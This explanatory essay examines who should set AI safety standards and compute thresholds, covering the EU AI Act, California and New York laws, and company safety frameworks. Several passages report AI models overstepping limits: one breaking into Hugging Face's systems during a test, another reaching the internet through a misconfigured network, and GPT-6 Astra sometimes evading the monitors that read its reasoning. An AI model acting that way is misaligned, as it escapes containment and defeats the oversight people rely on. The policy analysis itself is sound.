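# Who should set AI safety standards and compute thresholds, and whether the builders of enforcement tools should have a say

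## What has to be decided, and by whom it could be decided

An AI safety standard sets out in writing what counts as safe practice in developing or deploying artificial intelligence. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a duty, a review or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). AI companies also set their own thresholds in published policies, which promise stronger safeguards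 once a model shows certain dangerous abilities. Some treaty proposals would have states ban training above an agreed amount of computation.

People who agree that there should be AI safety standards and compute thresholds still disagree about who should set them. They also disagree about whether the engineers who build devices to measure or block computation should help write the rules.

### What a threshold can measure

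Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format computers use for decimals. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, it does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. One chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold, so developers train on thousands of chips at once.

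A threshold can measure other things than compute. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, gave the experts they surveyed a list of definitions. Risk, in that list, combines the probability that a harm occurs with the severity of the harm. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which further safeguards become necessary. The main types are these:

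- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A regulator might, for instance, allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people.
- A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer needs stronger safeguards. The ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would be an example.
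- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as 10²⁵ FLOP.
- A red line is an ability that no safeguard makes acceptable.

People define "capability threshold" differently. Schuett and colleagues include the safeguards in their definition, and they note that others mean the ability alone and treat the safeguards as a response to it. "Red line" has no agreed definition either.

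### A model between two lines

Take a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and 15 trillion tokens of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a standard language model the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain where the 6 comes from. (Their study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, shares a main title and one author, Lennart Heim, with the earlier paper.) For each token the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. So

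C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That puts the model well over the EU's line and at little more than a third of the line in California and New York.

The formula is rough but gives a close estimate. Erben and colleagues tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is close to the example in size, and got 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. A developer can also estimate compute without knowing anything about the model, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about 64 days to train the example model. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is within 30% of the true figure. An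 error of that size would not move the example across either threshold.

### Five tasks in one phrase

When people ask who should "set the rules" for such a model, they run together five tasks that different people could do.

The first decision is how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the example model might help somebody attack a power grid. Someone has to decide how probable that must be, and how many people it must endanger, before the developer owes the public more care. Measuring the model can't settle this, because it is a judgement about what people should have to bear and for what benefits. California's legislature made part of that judgement in *California SB 53* (2025), which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in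 a single incident of certain kinds. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, and this definition gives a number only for the severity.

Next, somebody has to choose a measurable proxy for risk and set a threshold, because nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. The example model's developer has duties under the EU's threshold that it would not have under California's, though the model is equally dangerous in both places. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU move to 10²⁶, which would drop the example model from the presumption. They argued that 10²⁵ catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and more models than a regulator can examine properly. They would aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced. (The research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ by June 2025, according to Rijo.) Technical knowledge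 narrows the choice of threshold but doesn't settle it, because how many models a regulator can examine depends on its budget.

Setting a compute threshold also means deciding which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run on general data, because later fine-tuning was usually small (around 1% of the pre-training total) and many downstream companies repeat it. California and the EU count the later stages too. In 2025 Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of R1's compute on those stages. Counting them makes no difference in the example, but it would decide whether California's law applied to a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and a similar split.

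A third group may build the enforcement tool, the device or program that checks compliance or blocks what the rule forbids. For the example model, it could be a short program that logs how many chips ran, for how long and how hard, and multiplies these figures. Its builders would still have to decide how to count operations. A chip does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and when two jobs in different formats share a chip, the utilisation log does not separate them. Erben and colleagues advise assuming the smaller format, which errs towards overcounting. In the worst case, a meter built that way would show 7.2 × 10²⁵ for the example model, and a run of 6 × 10²⁵ would appear as 1.2 × 10²⁶, over California's threshold, even though legislators had not changed that threshold. More ambitious designs put the meter on the chip itself and let it halt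 the run, which leaves less room to correct such a choice afterwards.

Someone also has to operate the tool by measuring the compute, keeping the logs and reporting the result, and whoever does this holds the evidence. At present it is mostly the developer. In the EU, the developer estimates the compute itself, records its assumptions, and notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The company that rents out the chips could do this for a customer's model, since it can see how much work the chips do without seeing the model's design.

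The last task is to judge a breach. The developer of the example model might have built it in two stages, starting the second from the parameters that the first had produced, and reported only the second stage, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count both stages, but they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Somebody must decide whether the developer broke the law or read it differently in good faith, and what the penalty should be. In the EU, the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it can impose fines from August 2026. In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the example model is too small to bring its developer under that law.

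A single statute can divide these tasks among several parties. California's legislature defined catastrophic risk and set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it left each large developer to define the capability thresholds for its own models. The developer also runs most of the checks, including the assessments. If it fails to follow its own published framework, the Attorney General can sue, and a court decides the case.

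### Why lawmakers start with compute

Other measures sit closer to risk than compute does. Its advantages lie mostly in when people can know it and who can check it.

A developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before training starts. The example model's final run would cost about $25 million in chip time at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, which they call optimistic, and a developer would plan spending on that scale. A regulator could therefore have the figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ before training and require protection against theft while the model was being trained. Tests for dangerous abilities can only be run later, once there is a model to test.

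Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company can report how many chips a customer used and for how long. If the developer submits two estimates, one based on the model's design and one on the hardware, a regulator can compare them. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. These checks work better for declared runs than for hidden ones. To find hidden runs, a regulator would need access to cloud companies' records, and Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checking is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

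Heim and Koessler add four more reasons. Compute is easy to calculate. It is hard to game, because with given methods a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. It rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Finally, it rises at least loosely with risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error in a regular pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring greater abilities, which tend to bring greater danger. Each of these links is imperfect, and the last also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

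This is why Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an initial filter. They think a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, and that heavy or irreversible ones need a better measure. A developer whose model crossed 10²⁵ would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. European law already treats online platforms similarly, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

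Such a filter can still let the wrong models through. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how to draft such laws, describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk, and warns that nested proxies easily drift from their purpose. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the low end of that range, the example model could perform like an unimproved model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its official count hardly changed and stayed below California's threshold. Developers also keep learning to get more capability from each operation, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

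Compute can still be useful as a first filter, since a regulator can catch some of the models it misses by other routes. The European Commission, for example, may designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold. The objection is stronger where compute is the only test. Most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed would not let compute alone determine whether a risk is unacceptable. A treaty that banned all training above a compute threshold would base the strictest possible rule on a crude measure, so its supporters would need a further argument, for instance that nobody could safely wait for the test results.

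### Four answers to "who decides?"

Each answer below can apply to some of the five tasks and not others. For example, somebody might want a parliament to set the acceptable risk and a licensed private body to check the logs.

- Developers should draw the lines for their own models, because they know those models best and can revise a policy quickly.
- Legislatures and the agencies they empower should do it, because their rules bind every developer and they answer to the public.
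- Private bodies with a government licence, which some proposals call independent verification organisations, should check developers against safety outcomes that public authorities have approved.
- States should agree on the lines together, because a model trained in one country can do harm in another.

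## Developers as their own rule-setters

AI developers set out their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

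### Why let developers choose

Developers usually encounter a danger before anyone else can. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rule that applied only from the day of release would have come too late. Developers can also act faster than any outside regulator could. Under changes OpenAI has made since the incident, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false when monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and otherwise they should pause the activity.

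Developers can also rewrite a rule quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July of that year. Models change about as fast. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company released its first model with "High" hacking ability in February 2026 and had one at the next level up by September. Few legislatures could draft, debate and pass a rule in those seven months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

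A company's framework can also serve as a trial for a later law. If a threshold proves vague or a test useless, the company can drop it without amending a statute, and lawmakers can copy what works. They have done so to some extent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California makes large developers publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Both the EU and California adopted the form of the company framework and let companies decide its content.

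These are good reasons to let developers measure their models and choose the safeguards, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much harm the public should risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's legislature set its threshold at more than 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI knows far more than legislators about its models, but that knowledge doesn't explain why its threshold should be so much higher. However, OpenAI adds that its safety work also covers many smaller harms, and it uses California's figures in a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

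### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows the usual steps. The company first chooses which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if OpenAI can measure it and can see a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must be immediate or irreparable, and impossible to cause with the tools of 2021. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI describes two levels in words. A model is High if it makes known kinds of harm considerably more likely, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

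OpenAI then tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a level. Experts can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges the evidence as a whole rather than relying on the score alone.

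The safeguards must deal with both malicious users and a model that does harm on its own. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company. Staff list the safeguards in a report with evidence of how well they work, and the Advisory Group decides whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A commentator objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

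The group only advises, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse the decision, and in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) added that the board's safety committee can delay a release. Everyone with a formal say in these decisions works for the company or sits on its board.

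### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI published its current definition of Critical cybersecurity capability in April 2025, when it had no model at that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's guideline for such a model was to "halt further development" until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

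The decision on Astra took less than a month:

- On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.
- On 18 August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
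- On 28 August it restarted a large run that it had held back.
- On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to open the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first.

The evidence came from test scores and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built its own test from 20 newer ones in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two new flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

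OpenAI had an excuse to stay at High, because its definition referred to "many" critical systems and it published only a handful of examples. It chose the cautious reading, although this meant delay and restricted access. It also took on new monitoring that, by its own estimate, needs about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

It is harder to check whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not state in its announcement what refusal rate would have been too low. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control than Sol over the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. When testers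 told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Someone at OpenAI had to weigh that against Astra's better results on other tests, but the company did not identify who in its announcements.

OpenAI also had to interpret its own instruction to halt. In August it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had not yet judged Astra to be Critical, and it could say that the new controls were the safeguards the guideline called for. A critic could reply that the framework calls for extreme caution with any model that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical. The critic could add that in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far, yet on 18 August 2026 it was still promising the update. Both readings are arguable, but OpenAI's prevailed because the framework gives no outsider the power to decide.

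On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* took these details from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI stopped quickly and at its own expense, but the model had gained access a month after the company announced stronger network isolation.

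### Can outsiders compare the thresholds?

Outsiders could at least see which company was stricter if they could translate one company's thresholds into another's. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempted this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wanted a common minimum that an auditor could check and any company could exceed.

Where people misuse AI to attack others, their common unit is expected harm per year. They divide attacks into types and for each type multiply three numbers:

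expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts of one kind a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $100 million. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, which adds $140 million and brings the expected harm to $240 million. The researchers then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 if the company publishes the model's parameters, because anyone could then copy the model and strip out its safety training. With a factor of 0.5 for restricted access, the model in the example would add $70 million.

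The results differed by field. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues judged that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, so a shared minimum is feasible. But OpenAI's trigger depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm it would add, so a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the version they examined. OpenAI's Critical level had no counterpart at either company, so, going by those documents, nobody could have asked in September whether a rival's model had crossed the threshold that Astra crossed.

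In biology, the researchers found too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they dropped expected harm and instead proposed asking whether a new model breaks the existing trend in AI progress. They think this covers what all three companies mean.

Even the cyber estimate is rough. The researchers chose illustrative values for the success rates, the number of attacks and the release factors. They use $500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, based on an estimate that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Victims reported $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024.) An auditor would also need test results, and companies often rely on private tests. They can have a good reason to keep tests private, as OpenAI did with its V8 flaws, because a model may learn the answers to a published test. Outsiders must then trust the score the company reports unless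 it lets someone check.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A developer that can revise its own rules quickly can also drop them when they become burdensome. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, matched levels of model capability with required safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which applied this commitment to training as well as release.

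Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. On this reasoning, if one company stops, its rivals will build the dangerous model anyway. The new version centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with a procedure for outside review. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that two years of use had taught it a great deal about the policy's shortcomings, and that the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

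The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. That goes too far, but the criticism has force. Anthropic's argument about rivals may well be right, but it also had rivals in 2023. A promise that a company can withdraw is least dependable when it is hardest to keep, which is also when a threshold for dangerous abilities matters most.

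Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over that year's changes. Yet OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 although no law required it to, so a framework alone does not show what a company will do under pressure.

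### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

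Each signatory therefore still sets its own thresholds and decides how much of the accord to honour. OpenAI already had a board committee and an advisory group, so the auditor may be the larger change there. An auditor of the Astra decision could have checked whether staff ran the tests and wrote the reports that OpenAI's framework calls for. The auditor would have needed a standard from outside that framework to judge whether a refusal rate of 91.5% was high enough.

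### Developers who ask for outside rules

Developers have argued that they should not set the rules alone. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to arrange this. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

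Their main argument is that a company that spends heavily on monitoring, or stops training for 11 days, loses ground to one that does neither. If everyone had to do the same, caution would be less of a competitive disadvantage. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", and a statement by Google DeepMind that its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. OpenAI repeated the point on 30 November 2026, when it asked the leading developers to agree on common standards, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before they passed each new capability threshold. The standards would also limit how much more intelligent than people an AI system may be, and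 these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

The worry is that the companies asking for rules would also shape them. They have the specialists, tests and vocabulary, and lawmakers who lack all three may copy the companies' wording. The framework OpenAI uses to comply with California's law and the EU's code already defines the top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Critical level OpenAI wrote for itself in 2025. California's law does not make one company's wording compulsory for all. If a national law did, smaller competitors might have to pass tests that a larger one had designed around its own models and could more easily afford.

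OpenAI's November proposal raises the same question about measurement. The company suggested using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ for models, alongside other tests. It published figures on its own models to help the industry agree on reference points. Rivals could fairly ask whether a scale OpenAI picked suits them too. But OpenAI's proposed condition for the first threshold is that developers can monitor a system's behaviour well enough, and OpenAI says Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. The condition could therefore constrain OpenAI too, which suggests that it did not want rules only to hold back its rivals.

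## Legislatures and agencies as rule-setters

A company's safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. Six firms signed the White House accord in September 2026, but a seventh that trained an equally dangerous model would have no obligations under it. A statute covers every developer that crosses its threshold and does business in its jurisdiction, and the government can fine those that ignore it. That would remove much of the disadvantage that cautious developers complain of, at least against rivals under the same law.

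Voters also have some influence over legislators but none over OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. That influence matters most in deciding how much risk is acceptable, a question on which a developer's technical knowledge gives it no special authority. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, tries to settle this question in law. It treats precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of both. Critics may object that this test lets a large benefit to some people excuse a large danger to others, but they can raise that objection with their elected representatives before the test becomes law.

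American agencies also have to make most of their rules in the open. An agency normally publishes its proposal, takes comments from the public, answers them, and waits another 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. A company that the rule harms can sue.

Legislatures and agencies can still make bad rules. Legislators hear a great deal from AI developers, who know more about the models than they do. California's lawmakers rewrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill, several times in 2024 after critics argued that it would stifle innovation. A government can also keep its rules secret, as the Trump administration has done with its current threshold for dangerous models. Much depends on how a law divides the work of setting rules, especially who may change a threshold after the law has passed.

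### Numbers in statutes and numbers in regulations

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares writing a compute threshold into a statute with letting an agency set it by regulation. Opponents have more chances to block a bill than a regulation, so agencies can issue more detailed rules and revise them more easily. Agencies can also build expertise in a narrow field, which legislators with many other duties rarely can. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy, and opponents have fewer grounds to challenge it in court. Many laws combine the two, with a general definition in the statute and a more technical one in a regulation.

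AI laws differ widely in how much they leave to agencies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, left the most to an agency. It described a "dual-use foundation model" as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. Companies developing such models had to report to the government. Since a company can't easily tell whether its model meets that description, the order told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger a report, and to update them regularly. Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

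Until Commerce acted, the order required reporting of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Commerce could have replaced both thresholds with test scores if it had thought them a better guide. A president can grant or withdraw such wide discretion by executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

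### How the EU handles a model near the threshold

The EU's legislators wrote 10²⁵ operations into the AI Act, but as a presumption that either side can displace. Take again the model with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations of training. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, the procedure runs like this:

1. The developer notifies the Commission. It may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. It might show, for example, that the model does far worse on general tests than the most advanced ones.
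2. The Commission decides whether the arguments hold up. If it rejects them, the developer has the full set of duties.
3. If training had stopped below 10²⁵, the Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk. It could do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts who must be independent of AI developers. It would consider seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.
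4. After a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed, if it has new reasons to offer.

The scientific panel can raise the alarm about a model, but only the Commission can designate it.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself, for instance because developers have learned to get more from the same compute. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that amends details of an EU law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and either can block the change. Erben and colleagues' proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ could therefore take effect without a new law.

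This gives the Commission a great deal of power, because it amends the threshold, rules on exceptions and fines developers. The main outside checks are the EU courts and the two legislators' veto. The advantage is that the Commission can correct the threshold in either direction, for a single model or for all of them.

### California and New York keep the number in the statute

SB 1047 would have given a California agency a narrower form of this power. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered models that reached that performance with less compute.

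The final version dropped this test and added a cost floor, so that a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. *Legal Considerations* points out that this change reversed how the definition's coverage would shift over time. The May version would have covered more models as developers became more efficient, and the final version fewer as computing became cheaper. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, so the cost floor would already have exempted it.

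A California bill would have had the state's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold each year from 2027. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts on safety and weapons, would have had to approve the agency's regulations. Neither body could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

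A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses 10²⁶ operations but gives no agency the power to change it, so any change requires a new law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend any updates to the legislature. The department must consider the thresholds used in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. It must also consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders could verify it.

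New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets the 10²⁶ threshold in statute. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 added a cost floor of $100 million, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law much closer to California's. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers and reports annually. It can make rules to carry out the law, but the legislature still sets the threshold.

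### Why the numbers age

As training algorithms improve, models below a fixed compute threshold can become more capable. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, an eighth of the original amount. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the required compute could fall by a factor of about 3 to 28 over two years.

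Computing also gets cheaper, so more models cross the threshold, including some no longer near the frontier. The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when its export rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding the cutoff, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls did little for several years.

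Sara Hooker, who then led the AI developer Cohere's research lab, made the broader case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Training compute also doesn't measure gains made after training, such as from giving a model tools. She also didn't find good evidence that risk changes at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in particular.

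Hooker still wanted to use compute, combined with other measures of risk. She suggested a threshold that moves with the field, for instance by catching the top few per cent of models released in a given period. Legislators would not need to update such a threshold. But a developer could not know before training where it would fall, a factor that California's Department of Technology has to consider. And if every new model became dangerous, a relative threshold would still catch only the largest.

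In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models. A developer's duties would begin when it spent a certain amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Many of the dangers they have in mind come from how a company works as a whole, including how well it guards its models and how it uses them internally, and rules for individual models can miss these. A spending threshold also doesn't depend on which stage of training used the compute. However, a small firm might build a dangerous model while spending less than the threshold, perhaps by learning from a larger firm's work.

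The choice of financial measure also affects which developers a law covers. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticized an early federal draft for using only revenue, which would have let a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell train frontier models without any duties under the draft. The FRONTIER Act now applies its basic duties based on compute alone and uses both revenue and spending to decide which developers have additional duties.

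Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a threshold should only trigger scrutiny. This addresses the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it is a weaker response to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because nobody examines a model that stays below the threshold. To catch those models, a law needs something like the EU's power of designation or the performance test that was removed from SB 1047. Hooker's argument is therefore strongest against a threshold that is used alone and that nobody can lower.

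### Who should be able to move them

Developers have a fair claim to know their duties before they spend heavily on a training run. A threshold set in statute gives them that knowledge, and an agency can provide much of it by giving notice of changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, and only for duties that arise after that.

An agency might also use its power to regulate firms the legislature never meant to cover. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by allowing the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, to raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others.

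But this protection against overreach works against the bill's aim. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms, which make models trained with less compute more dangerous and so are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose the first review found that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could now do what had once needed 10²⁶. The Under Secretary could publish that finding, but only Congress could bring the model under the law. A better compromise might let the agency lower the threshold within limits set by Congress, or lower it for a fixed period, after which the change would lapse unless Congress agreed to keep it.

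An agency's staff and budget would determine whether it knew enough to choose well. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for the technical work in President Trump's latest order, including the tests meant to identify dangerous models. An agency with few experts might have to rely on the companies' advice, and would then be no more independent of them than a legislature is.

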